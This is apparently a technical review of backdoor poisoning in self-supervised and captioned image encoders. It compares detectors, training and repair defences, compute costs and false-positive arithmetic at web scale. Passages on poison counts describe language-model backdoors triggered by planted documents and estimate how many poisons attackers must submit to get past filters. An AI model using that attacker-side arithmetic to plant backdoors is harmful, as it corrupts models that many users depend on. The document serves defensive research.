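Using a public encoder as the detection model would save the whole first run. But it has the same problem as the clusters from curation: an encoder trained on other data has no reason to group images by a trigger that it has never seen. Tejankar and colleagues' results for a clean ViT-B fit this explanation. When they pasted triggers on the 4,950 test photos, the classifier mistook an average of 27 for the target category, compared with 1,709 for the backdoored ViT-B. With a clean encoder, PatchSearch would therefore give the trigger a low score. (If the images have captions, a public encoder can at least check whether each picture matches its caption.)

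A possible compromise is to continue training a public encoder on the suspect images. Pan and colleagues tested ASSET in a similar setting, using networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on poisoned, labelled CIFAR-10 images. ASSET found 95% to 99% of the poisons. The seven other detectors averaged between 30% and 70%, and the researchers suggest that pretraining makes poisons harder to separate from clean images. The poison rates were 5% and 20%, so these results are little evidence of how well the detectors would find a few hundred poisons in a billion unlabelled images.

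### Keeping the encoder from learning the trigger

The defender can also change the training so that the encoder doesn't learn the backdoor, which makes a second run unnecessary. Tejankar and colleagues tested *i*-CutMix, which pastes a random piece of another image into each training image. The encoder has to match the result to both images, in proportion to the area each covers.

| Encoder | Attack success without and with *i*-CutMix | Accuracy on normal photos without and with *i*-CutMix |
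|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | 34.5%, 4.9% | 70.6%, 75.6% |
| ResNet-18, BYOL | 42.0%, 7.4% | 66.5%, 67.0% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2 | 14.2%, 2.5% | 50.0%, 55.4% |

Pasting a piece of an image takes almost no computation, and accuracy went up in all three cases, so *i*-CutMix would be worth considering even without an attacker. It doesn't remove the backdoor completely, since the poisoned ViT-B trained with *i*-CutMix still had an attack success rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.3% for a clean ViT-B trained the same way.

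The pasted piece has to come from a real image. In a test with Rottweilers, *i*-CutMix cut the errors on triggered photos from 1,412 to 268, while pasting a black box left 1,333 and random noise left 1,480. So the improvement doesn't come from covering part of the image, which might sometimes hide the trigger. The researchers think that real pieces force the encoder to consider the whole image instead of relying on one small patch. They tested *i*-CutMix only against patches, and if they are right about why it works, it may do little against CTRL, whose trigger covers the whole image.

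*i*-CutMix also makes detection harder. An encoder that has barely learned the trigger makes a poor detection model, so Tejankar and colleagues searched for poisons with models trained without *i*-CutMix. After removing the poisons, they used *i*-CutMix to train the final encoder, and the ViT-B's attack success rate fell to 0.4%. A developer who wants both defences therefore needs a detection model separate from the main encoder.

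Training a masked autoencoder is another way to resist patch triggers, but it can reduce accuracy. With 1% of the labels for fine-tuning, a poisoned masked autoencoder classified 65.7% of normal photos correctly, compared with 78.2% for a MoCo-v3 encoder protected by PatchSearch and *i*-CutMix. With 10%, their accuracy was almost equal (84.0% and 84.9%). Masked autoencoders don't resist every trigger, since the CTRL attack worked on one in the ASSET tests.

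### Repairing the encoder instead of retraining it

Users often adapt an encoder to their own task, which can weaken a backdoor. When Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned the whole poisoned ViT-B on clean, labelled photos instead of only adding a classifier, the errors on triggered photos fell from 1,709 to 686, which is still an attack success rate of 14%. They note that a very high learning rate could erase the backdoor but would also erase much of what the encoder had learned.

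Fine-tuning takes less compute than a second training run only if there are few tasks. Oquab and colleagues put fine-tuning on the full ImageNet at about 1,000 GPU-hours, so 22 tasks of that size would take as much compute as training the largest DINOv2 encoder again. Each task would also need its own copy of the encoder, whereas DINOv3's developers want one unchanged encoder to serve many tasks. The labelled data may also be poisoned. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) addresses the case where both the encoder and the later training data contain backdoors.

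A more targeted repair uses the reconstructed trigger, as SSL-Cleanse does. With CLIP-Inspector, Jindal and colleagues added the reconstructed trigger to clean images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the model for a few steps. For one attack, the success rate fell from 98.5% to 7.6%, while accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%. Unlike SSL-Cleanse, CLIP-Inspector needs labels for this repair.

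The flagged images can also be used to weaken the backdoor. Pan and colleagues trained classifiers to do worse on the images that ASSET had flagged, so that the classifiers unlearned the link between the trigger and the target category. Against attackers who had full knowledge of ASSET, this reduced all seven attack success rates to 3.2% or less. For one attack, ASSET had wrongly flagged 37% of the clean images, and unlearning reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 71.2%. The researchers applied unlearning after retraining on filtered data. It might also work on the original encoder, which would avoid the second training run, but self-supervised training would need a version without labels.

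Finally, the developer can leave the encoder alone and filter the images that users submit. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes a filter for finished vision encoders that needs no retraining. DEFUSE can also clean a suspicious image by adding noise to it and redrawing it with the diffusion model. This reduced the success rates of two attacks on CLIP from 95.2% to 8.0% and from 88.9% to zero. But the encoder then correctly recognised only 22% and 28% of the redrawn images, compared with about 60% of normal photos.

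In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen and colleagues train a small network to repair an image's damaged embedding instead of the image itself, using embeddings of the same image from trusted public encoders as a guide. Across seven attacks on encoders trained without captions, the repair lowered the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4%. The rates for individual attacks after repair ranged from 0.03% to 18%.

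Filtering adds computation for every image that anyone runs through the encoder. With two public ViT-B encoders, it takes about 194 extra GPU-hours per billion images, so it would take more than 300 billion images to use as much GPU time as a second DINOv3 run. Redrawing images takes much more GPU time. If DEFUSE needs nine of its usual 30 steps to clean an image, it would use about 32,000 GPU-hours per billion images and exceed the second run's total after two billion. A filter also protects only the people who use it, which is a serious weakness for an encoder that anyone can download.

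## Do the faster detectors built for captioned images work without captions?

Some detectors can search millions of images in minutes, but researchers built them for CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. The training aims to give each image an embedding similar to its own caption's and dissimilar to those of other images' captions.

Captions make the attack easier, because the attacker can paste a trigger on pictures of anything and caption them all "a photo of a banana". In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor this way with a 100% attack success rate by poisoning 0.01% of the data, or about 230 of 2.3 million image-caption pairs. They then found 95% of these poisons with a simple measure of how isolated an image is, while flagging only 0.25% of the clean images.

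### Measuring how isolated an image is

The defender first trains a CLIP model on the suspect data. The detector then takes a random batch of 2,048 image-caption pairs, computes their embeddings and measures how far each image is from its nearest neighbours in the batch, which can be images or captions.

The simplest score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, or k-distance. Huang and colleagues set k to 16, but a k of 2 makes a simpler example. A clean photo whose two nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.2 and 0.3 would have a k-distance of 0.3, while a poisoned photo whose neighbours are at 0.8 and 0.9 would have a k-distance of 0.9.

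Some clean images also have distant neighbours, simply because they show something uncommon. The simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF, allows for this by comparing an image's k-distance with those of its neighbours:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) × [d(q)/d(o₁) + … + d(q)/d(oₖ)],

where d is the k-distance and o₁ to oₖ are the k nearest neighbours of image q. If the poison's two neighbours have k-distances of 0.3 and 0.45, its SLOF is (0.9/0.3 + 0.9/0.45)/2 = 2.5. A clean image with the same k-distance of 0.9, in a region where its neighbours are equally spread out, gets (0.9/0.9 + 0.9/0.9)/2 = 1.

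With random batches, the detector compares each image with about 4,100 items (2,047 other images and 2,048 captions), however large the dataset is, so doubling the dataset doubles the work. Comparing every image with every other one would be slow, because the work would quadruple each time the dataset doubled. With 1,024 numbers per embedding, the batch comparisons take about 2 × 1,024 × 4,100, or 8 million, operations per image, while computing the embedding with a ViT-B takes 35 billion.

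The researchers tested detection on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, using the 2.3 million image-caption pairs they could still download. Detection took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or one GPU-hour. At the same rate, a billion images would take about 435 GPU-hours. The researchers also tested CC12M, which is about four times as large, and estimated that it takes four times as much GPU time.

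Cognitive Distillation, an older detector, took 11.2 hours on the same hardware. For each image, it runs a 100-step search for the smallest part that still produces the same output from the model. A billion images would take about 19,500 GPU-hours (11.2 × 4 × 435).

Neither time includes training the CLIP model, which took about 100 GPU-hours for 30 epochs. At that speed, one epoch on a billion pairs would take about 1,450 GPU-hours (100/30 × 435), more than three times as long as detection.

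### Results on captioned images

Huang and colleagues tested the detector with two image encoders, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. These are some of the results for SLOF. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance.

| Attack | ResNet-50: AUC | ResNet-50: false positive rate at 95% recall | ViT-B/16: AUC | ViT-B/16: false positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, captions changed to the target | 99.9% | 0.25% | 96.4% | 22.9% |
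| Faint picture blended over the image, captions changed | 99.9% | 0.03% | 88.4% | 62.7% |
| Faint wave pattern, captions changed | 99.7% | 0.04% | 97.3% | 13.0% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 97.1% | 11.2% | 71.5% | 79.1% |

The attack in the last row is the most similar to the Rottweiler attack. The attacker pasted the patch only on images whose captions already mentioned the target, so the captions still matched the pictures. Detection was worst on this attack with both encoders. The attack succeeded only 19% of the time on the ViT, compared with 95% on the ResNet, so the ViT may not have learned the trigger well enough for the detector to find it.

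The blended picture attack succeeded 95.8% of the time on the ViT, so weak attacks don't explain all of the ViT's poor results. In that case, plain k-distance did much better than SLOF, with a false positive rate of 0.07%. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to find the poisons and then training any encoder on the remaining data.

A larger dataset made the attack with unchanged captions harder to detect. With the ResNet-50, SLOF's AUC fell from 97.1% on CC3M to 89.7% on CC12M, although the attack worked about equally well on both. For the patch with changed captions, the AUC fell only from 99.9% to 99.5%.

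The researchers also scored CC3M with DAO, a variant of SLOF that adjusts for how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. They removed the 10% of the dataset with the highest scores and trained a new model on the rest. The success rate of the patch attack fell from 100% to zero, and with unchanged captions it fell from 95% to zero. For an attack with three triggers and several targets, it fell less, from 74.7% to 15%. Accuracy hardly changed (from 17.0% to 16.2% for the patch attack), though these models were weak to begin with.

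### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also looked at the CC3M images with the highest scores. Some were placeholders with the text "this image is no longer available", which helps explain why removing 10% of the data did so little harm. Others were similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". This caption appeared 798 times, in about 0.03% of the pairs.

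The researchers suspected that these pictures had accidentally created a backdoor. They used trigger inversion to look for a pattern that would move other images' embeddings towards the caption. When they pasted the recovered pattern onto ImageNet test photos, their CLIP model matched 92.4% of them to the birthday cake caption. They repeated this with a public OpenCLIP model trained on CC12M, and the recovered pattern worked 98.9% of the time.

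As a check, they searched for a pattern that would make the model mistake photos for great white sharks. Two searches produced patterns that worked only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the birthday cake search started from a picture of one of the cakes and the shark searches started from random patterns. Still, the large difference suggests the model had learned an unusually strong link between the cakes and their caption.

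An encoder trained without captions would have no phrase to link the cakes to, but it could still learn to recognise them as a group.

### Can poisons be both clustered and isolated?

PatchSearch relies on poisons forming clusters, while the detector by Huang and colleagues relies on their being isolated. The birthday cakes show how the same images can be both clustered and isolated. The 798 similar pictures with the same caption should form a cluster in the whole dataset. But a random batch of 2,048 contains only 0.7 of them on average (798/2.3 million × 2,048), so the 16th nearest neighbour of a cake in the batch almost always shows something else.

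The same reasoning applies to poisons if they lie far from the clean images and a batch contains fewer than 16 of them. That requires a poison rate below about 0.8% (16/2,048). At the 0.5% used in most of the PatchSearch tests, a batch would contain about ten poisons. With 650 poisons in a billion images, it would contain 0.0013 on average.

In practice, the detector tolerated more poisons than this. With the patch trigger, the k-distance had an AUC of 100% at a 5% poison rate, when a batch contains about 100 poisons. Huang and colleagues observed that the region around poisons was sparser than that around clean images, so a poison may be unusually far even from other poisons. At a 10% poison rate, SLOF's AUC fell to 63%, but raising k from 16 to 256 restored it to almost 100%.

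Random batches therefore save computation and may also help the detector find poisons. If it compared each image with all one billion, a poison's 16 nearest neighbours would probably be other poisons, and the poison might no longer look isolated.

But a small batch also makes harmless images look isolated. If one image in 10,000 is a scan of sheet music, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 scans on average. A comparison set of a million random images would contain about 100 scans but only 0.65 poisons, so only the scans would have close neighbours. Comparing an image with a million embeddings takes about 2 billion operations, or 6% of a ViT-B run. There seems to be no published test of using a larger comparison set, and it wouldn't help with harmless images that are as rare as the poisons.

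### Encoders trained on images alone

The detector needs the poisons to lie far from clean images, which may not happen without captions. Chen and colleagues, who designed DEFUSE, state that the density property doesn't hold for attacks on visual contrastive encoders, which learn by comparing variants of images. They tested the detector by Huang and colleagues on both kinds of encoder:

| Attack | Encoder | Area under the precision-recall curve | Recall with 1% poisoned |
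|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured square | ResNet-18, images only | 0.52 | 8.5% |
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18, images only | 0.61 | 13.6% |
| Patch with changed captions | CLIP | 0.96 | 93.8% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP | 0.69 | 19.5% |

Guessing would score about 0.5 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. In the test with 1% poisoned, removing the permitted 10% of the data at random would find about 10% of the poisons. The detector did no better than chance against the coloured square in either test. After filtering and retraining, the attack success rate was 70.9%, higher than the 51.2% without a defence.

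These results support the claim about image-only encoders, but captions weren't the only difference between the tests. BadCLIP, which uses optimised noise as its trigger, mostly escaped detection even on CLIP. Chen and colleagues also ran CTRL on CLIP, and it mostly escaped detection too, with an area of 0.47. A stealthy attack can evidently defeat the detector with or without captions.

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives a likely reason for the failure on image-only encoders. Poisons and clean images of the target category often form separate clusters in labelled training, even though they share a label, but they overlap heavily in contrastive training. The paper reports this difference for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100.

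If the groups overlap, a poisoned Rottweiler photo will have clean Rottweilers as neighbours. A random batch of 2,048 ImageNet-100 photos contains about 20 Rottweilers, so most of the poisoned photo's 16 nearest neighbours would be Rottweilers at ordinary distances. A batch drawn from a billion web images might contain no other Rottweilers, but then a clean Rottweiler photo would look as isolated as a poisoned one.

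PatchSearch can work despite some overlap between poisoned and clean images. If a cluster contains both poisoned and clean photos of Rottweilers, the search still has a chance of picking a poisoned one. It then scores the patch by its effect on other images, so it doesn't matter how close the poisoned photo was to clean ones.

### Filtering before any training

Training the CLIP model took the most computation in the method by Huang and colleagues. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that avoids this training by using fixed public encoders. The filter looks for pairs whose image and caption don't seem to match. For example, if a cat photo has the caption "a photo of a banana", the captions of similar photos will mention cats instead.

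TraceGuard computes six measures for each pair:

- Image-to-text support is the average similarity between the pair's caption and the captions of the ten most similar images.
- Text-to-image support starts with the ten most similar captions and compares their images with the pair's image.
- Neighbour disagreement compares two routes through the dataset, one from similar images to similar captions and the other in the opposite order. It is high if the routes lead to different pairs.
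- The support gap is high if the pair's neighbours are similar to it in their images but not in their captions, or the other way round.
- Text-span frequency is the share of the dataset that contains the caption's most common phrase.
- Erasure gain is how much the image-to-text support rises when one phrase is deleted from the caption.

TraceGuard combines these measures into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each pair in the top 10%. It uses the counts to choose which pairs to remove and how many, and also looks for uncommon phrases that the suspicious pairs share.

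Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard found an average of 98.4% of the poisons and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean examples. In the same comparison, the detector by Huang and colleagues found only 7.4% of the poisons on average. It found 4.8% for the patch attack, which it had detected almost perfectly in their own tests. One possible reason is that the patch test in this comparison used only 100,000 pairs from CC3M, which may be too few to train a useful CLIP model.

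Some of TraceGuard's results differ greatly from its average. It found every poison from an attack called BadCLIP++ in the main comparison, but a separate test found none at any of four poison rates below 5%. Replacing its usual CLIP encoder with a ViT-B/16 version lowered recall on the same attack from 100% to 1%.

It also removes data from clean datasets. In tests by Li and colleagues, it removed 5% to 10% of the data in single-source datasets and 20% of the data in a mixture of sources. A web collection is also a mixture, and even at a 5.4% false positive rate, the detector would remove 54 million of a billion clean images.

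### TraceGuard's running time

Finding neighbours by comparing every image with every other takes about N² comparisons, so for datasets of more than 30,000 pairs, TraceGuard uses an approximate search that links each embedding to similar ones and follows the links. The remaining work grows in proportion to N log N + Nk². The N log N term comes from sorting the rankings, and the Nk² term comes from the two-step routes in the disagreement measure, of which each pair has at most k² = 100. Between 600,000 and a billion images, log N grows by only about half, so these steps shouldn't be a problem.

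The largest dataset that Li and colleagues timed had 591,753 examples. Computing the embeddings and initial scores took 79 to 107 minutes, depending on the encoder, and the later steps took 111 to 128 minutes, for a total of 3.2 to 3.9 hours. A billion images are 1,690 times as many, so at the same speed they would take about 5,400 to 6,600 hours. The machine had six H100 cards, so this would be up to 40,000 GPU-hours if the program kept all of them busy. The true figure could be lower, because the time for the later steps grew more slowly than the dataset in the tests.

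The image encoder would take little of that time. TraceGuard's ViT-B/32 divides an image into 49 squares instead of 196, so a pass over a billion images should take about 25 GPU-hours. Faster code for the neighbour search and the phrase deletions might therefore save a lot of time. Storing the embeddings of a billion images and their captions would take about 2 terabytes, at 512 numbers per embedding and two bytes per number.

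### Could generated captions replace the missing text?

All six of TraceGuard's measures use captions. Without captions, it could only measure how similar an image is to its nearest images, which is another form of density. Li and colleagues tested image density separately on five attacks, with a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images. For four of the attacks, this method found between 3% and 7% of the poisons, about the same as chance. It found 75% for the fifth attack, which concentrates its poisons among similar images.

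TraceGuard also found all the poisons from two attacks designed for image-only encoders, after each image was given its class name as a caption. It wrongly removed none of the clean images in one case and 10% in the other. But class names are labels, which a self-supervised dataset doesn't have. Repeated class names could also have made the poisons easier to find, since TraceGuard looks for shared phrases. One of the two attacks had a success rate of only 0.02% without any defence, so that test is weak evidence about whether TraceGuard can stop a working backdoor.

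A captioning model could write the missing text, but it would probably describe a poisoned Rottweiler photo as a Rottweiler. Similar images would then have similar captions, so TraceGuard would have no mismatch to detect. In the attacks on CLIP with changed captions, the mismatch comes from text that the attacker wrote. A generated caption could still help if it mentioned the trigger, because all the poisoned images would share an uncommon phrase such as "a small coloured square". It wouldn't help with CTRL, because people hardly notice that trigger and a captioning model would probably not mention it.

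Chen and colleagues did get a useful signal from generated captions in DEFUSE, but they used them for a different task, checking whether a redrawn picture still matched the original. With captions, the AUC was 0.96 for the patch attack on CLIP, 0.83 for CTRL and 0.89 for BadEncoder. With DINOv2 embeddings, it was 1.00, 0.90 and 0.93. These tests used triggered photos of things other than the attacker's target, so the photos' embeddings did not match their content.

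Captioning a billion images would also take about 43,000 GPU-hours with Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, the model Chen and colleagues used. This estimate assumes that the model processes 350 words and image pieces per image. It uses about 22 billion parameters for each one, so captioning an image would take 2 × 22 billion × 350, or 1.5 × 10¹³, operations. By the same calculation, a model with a billion parameters would take about 1,900 GPU-hours to caption a billion images.

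Many web images come with captions, even if the developers don't use them for training. A defender could train a CLIP model on the images and captions to look for poisons, then train the final encoder on the remaining images without their captions. But the attacker can write captions that fit the pictures, such as "my Rottweiler in the garden". In the closest test, a patch attack with unchanged captions, Huang and colleagues had to flag 11% of the clean images to find 95% of the poisons.

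## What happens to a detector's errors when poisons are one in a million?

A detector that flags 11% of clean images would flag about 110 million out of a billion. Most detectors had much lower false positive rates in their tests, where usually at least one image in 2,000 was a poison. But if only one in a million is a poison, a billion images contain 1,000 poisons, and even a false positive rate of 0.5% would flag about 5 million clean images.

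### Calculating precision

Suppose a dataset has N images and a poison rate of π, and a detector has a recall of R and a false positive rate of F. The detector flags RπN of the πN poisons and F(1 − π)N of the (1 − π)N clean images. Precision is the share of flagged images that are poisons, so N cancels out:

precision = Rπ / [Rπ + F(1 − π)].

At a poison rate of 0.5%, as in most of the ImageNet-100 tests, a detector with 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate would have a precision of 49%. In a billion images, it would flag 4.75 million poisons and 4.975 million clean images. At one poison per million, the same billion images would contain 1,000 poisons. The detector would catch 950 of them, miss 50 and still flag about 5 million clean images. Its precision would fall to 0.019%, or about one poison in every 5,300 flagged images.

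When poisons are rare, precision is roughly π × R/F, where π is the fraction of images that are poisoned, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. Here R/F is 190, so if one image in a million is poisoned, only about 190 in every million flagged images are poisons. For half of the flagged images to be poisons at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.95 per million.

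The next table applies some of the measured error rates to a billion images with 1,000 poisons. It assumes that the rates stay the same at this scale, which nobody has tested.

| Detector and test | Poisons missed | Clean images flagged | Flagged images per poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch, ViT-B | 12 | 7 million | 7,100 |
| ASSET, coloured square, BYOL | 114 | 1.8 million | 2,000 |
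| Density detector, patch with changed captions | 50 | 2.5 million | 2,600 |
| TraceGuard, average of 19 attacks | 16 | 54 million | 55,000 |

This is an old problem in computer security. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that intrusion detectors need a very low false alarm rate. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), researchers still don't have a clear idea of how low it must be.

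Small datasets can't show whether a detector's false positive rate is low enough. If a detector flags none of n clean images, we can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. For the 126,350 clean images in a poisoned ImageNet-100, that limit is about 24 per million, so a detector that flagged none of them could still raise up to about 24,000 false alarms in a billion images. Li and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.00% for TraceGuard in three of their 19 tests, but a rate that rounds to 0.00% could mean up to 50,000 false alarms in a billion images.

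Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how badly precision can carry over from one dataset to another. Their detector used sudden moves in US stock futures to detect economic announcements, and they could check every detection against official release dates. On days with a scheduled Federal Reserve meeting, precision was 100%. On the first Fridays of months, when 82% of the time windows contained an announcement, it was 91%. These two groups average 95.5%, but on ordinary business days, when only 10.5% of the windows contained an announcement, precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicted using the recall for those days. Recall also varied, from 90% on the meeting days to about 66% on the business days, so a defender can't assume that it will stay the same on new data either.

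### Which error matters more?

Losing 5 million clean images out of a billion may not matter. DINOv2 and DINOv3 kept only about a tenth of their raw images, so replacing another 0.5% would be easy.

But the losses wouldn't be spread evenly. The detector could flag all 100,000 sheet music scans from the earlier example, and they would still make up only 2% of the 5 million false alarms. The encoder would learn nothing about sheet music, and a test on common objects wouldn't reveal that gap. Li and colleagues warn that unusual but harmless examples can get extreme scores, and that removing more data from some sources than others can change what the dataset contains. A developer could check for this by grouping images by subject and comparing how many the detector flags in each group.

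Human review of the flagged images is no longer a realistic check. At one second per image, 5 million images would take about 1,400 hours, which a large company could pay for. But a reviewer would see only one poison every hour and a half on average, and wouldn't notice a CTRL trigger at all. If reviewers recognised 90% of the poisons and wrongly rejected 1% of the clean images, they would reject 855 poisons and 50,000 clean images. A spot check wouldn't help either. A random sample of 1,000 flagged images would contain only 0.19 poisons on average, so a defender who found none still wouldn't know whether anyone had attacked the dataset.

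Missed poisons are more dangerous than false alarms because they can leave a working backdoor in the encoder. A defender should therefore usually accept more false alarms to get higher recall, as long as the lost images can be replaced. Precision matters more if the defender wants to prove an attack happened or find out who uploaded the poisoned images.

### Using two detectors in sequence

A second detector can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose detector A has the same error rates as before, and detector B has 90% recall and a 0.2% false positive rate. The defender can remove only the images that both detectors flag, or every image that at least one of them flags. For a billion images with 1,000 poisons, the results would be:

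| Images removed | Poisons removed | Poisons left | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by A | 950 | 50 | 5 million |
| Flagged by both | 855 | 145 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by A or B | 995 | 5 | 7 million |

If an image is removed only when both detectors flag it, their rates multiply. Recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and the false positive rate is 0.005 × 0.002, or ten per million. About one in 13 removed images is a poison, so people could review them all. If an image is removed when either detector flags it, a poison survives only if both miss it, so 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of poisons survive.

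These calculations assume that the detectors' errors are independent, meaning that B flags the same share of clean images whether or not A has flagged them, and likewise for poisons. That is unlikely, because different detectors often flag the same unusual images. Suppose a million of the clean images are watermarked pictures, scans and other oddities, and both detectors flag all of them. Each detector's overall false positive rate can stay the same, but the number of clean images flagged by both rises from 10,000 to about a million. Only one in 1,200 of the images flagged by both is then a poison.

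The detectors can also miss the same poisons. If B also misses all 50 poisons that A misses because their triggers are faint, removing every image that A or B flags leaves 50 poisons instead of five.

TraceGuard similarly combines five rankings, and Li and colleagues caution that the rankings share some measures. They describe the result as a count of agreements, not a probability that an example is poisoned. TraceGuard also removes examples from clean datasets, which shows that several measures can agree on harmless data.

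It therefore makes sense to combine detectors that work in different ways. For example, A could compare images with a clean base set, as ASSET does, and B could paste patches from flagged images onto test images, as PatchSearch does. Testing 5 million images this way, with 1,000 test images each, would take as much computation as five passes over a billion images, or about 485 GPU-hours on a ViT-B. PatchSearch's normal search would take 63 passes. But B would miss poisons with triggers like CTRL's, so the defender would need a separate check for those. Both detectors could also fail together if they shared a detection model that hadn't learned the backdoor.

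### How many poisons can remain?

Whether 50 missed poisons matter depends on whether the poison count or the poison rate determines an attack's success. If the rate does, an attacker needs more poisons for a larger dataset, but if the count does, a few hundred may be enough for a dataset of any size.

The best evidence on how many poisons an attack needs comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made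 up 1.6 parts per million of the training text.

In another experiment, researchers continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on poisoned text so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisons the model had seen. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, so poisons late in the training data may be more dangerous than early ones.

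For images, the closest evidence comes from encoders trained with captions. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP models on between 50,000 and 3 million captioned images. With 300 poisons, the attack was about equally strong at every dataset size. With 75, its strength held steady up to a million images but fell at two and three million. The number of poisons an attacker needs may therefore grow with the dataset, but much more slowly. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with a million parameters but worked consistently on one with 30 million.

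*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes the opposite experiment, which kept the poison rate fixed while the dataset grew. The attack's success rose quickly once there were enough poisons, then levelled off. If only the rate mattered, success should not have changed with the dataset's size.

No one seems to have run such an experiment on encoders trained without captions. Poisoned captions and gibberish documents directly train the model to respond to the trigger in a particular way, while an image-only encoder has to learn to associate the trigger with the target from pictures that contain both. Clean photos of the target category could also outnumber a few hundred poisons so heavily that the trigger has no effect on the encoder.

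The number of poisons that can safely remain after filtering also seems to depend on the kind of training. On labelled CIFAR-10 images, Pan and colleagues found that attacks still succeeded more than 30% of the time when more than 30 poisons remained. In their self-supervised test with BYOL, ASSET detected 94.6% of 500 CTRL poisons, leaving 27. The attack success rate fell from 39.7% to 4.4%, compared with 1.1% for a clean encoder. A similar number of leftover poisons did much less harm without labels, but the triggers were also different.

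The labelled result also appears in speech. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports that a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to sharply raise the attack's success rate in a system that recognises spoken commands. Removing 99% of the poisons in that study still left 54.

High recall alone is not enough to stop an attack. TraceGuard found 91% of the poisons in its test of the ToxicTextCLIP attack. In a follow-up test, Li and colleagues removed only the poisons TraceGuard had detected, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. When they removed all the poisons, the rate fell to 1.6%.

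If we take 30 missed poisons as a rough limit, a detector must find 97% of 1,000 poisons but 99.7% of 10,000. An attacker who adds more poisons therefore raises the share that the detector must find.

### Can the attacker just submit more poisons?

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) argue that filtering does little more than raise the number of poisons an attacker has to submit. If a filter removes a share p of the poisons, the attacker must submit 1/(1 − p) times as many to get the same number through. Getting 250 documents past a filter takes 2,500 submissions if it removes 90% of poisons and 25,000 if it removes 99%. They don't consider either number a barrier on the web. They suggest judging a filter by how many extra poisons it forces the attacker to submit, a figure that none of the defence papers they surveyed reports.

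The same arithmetic applies to losses during ordinary data collection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a language model's training data. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages examined. Text extraction kept 71.9% of simulated comments, and later filters kept 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages (250/0.0013). Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

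Suppose an attack needs 300 poisoned images in the training set. If curation keeps a tenth of the images and a detector then removes 95% of the remaining poisons, the attacker has to upload 300 × 10 × 20, or 60,000 poisons. The number could be much lower if the poisons resemble the images the curators are looking for.

Xu and colleagues assume that adding more poisons takes almost no effort and that the filter catches the same share however many there are. The first assumption is mostly reasonable for images. A program can paste a coloured square on thousands of photos in minutes, though hosting them on many different sites would take more effort, especially if the developers limit how many images they accept from each source.

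The attacker also needs enough photos of the target category. Getting 650 Rottweiler poisons past a detector with 95% recall would take 13,000. If the attacker pasted a square onto existing web photos, deduplication might match them with the originals and discard many. Carlini and Terzis argue that attackers can always find a way around duplicate detection, for example by adding faint noise to evade a check for exact copies. A copy-detection network like the one used for DINOv2 should be harder to fool. The attacker could instead generate 13,000 new pictures, which would take about one GPU-hour by the earlier estimate for Stable Diffusion XL. A rare target category would leave fewer photos to copy, but wouldn't stop an attacker who can generate convincing pictures of it.

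The second assumption is weaker, because a larger group of poisons can be easier to find. If a billion images contained 13,000 poisons instead of 650, PatchSearch would have to score only 770,000 random images to find ten, which would take less than one pass instead of 15. The clusters would also contain more poisons. A density detector that looks at random batches of 2,048 images would benefit less, since each batch would still contain only 0.03 poisons on average.

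Pan and colleagues tested several detectors with different numbers of poisons among the 50,000 labelled images of CIFAR-10. The table shows how many patch-trigger poisons each detector missed. Spectral looks for the main direction in which embeddings vary, and ABL looks for images that the model learns unusually quickly. The last row shows what Xu and colleagues' argument would predict for a filter that always catches 95% of poisons.

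| Detector | 500 poisons | 2,500 poisons | 10,000 poisons | 25,000 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 17 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| Spectral | 37 | 109 | 817 | 7,963 |
| ABL | 32 | 365 | 4,590 | 1,944 |
| Constant 95% recall | 25 | 125 | 500 | 1,250 |

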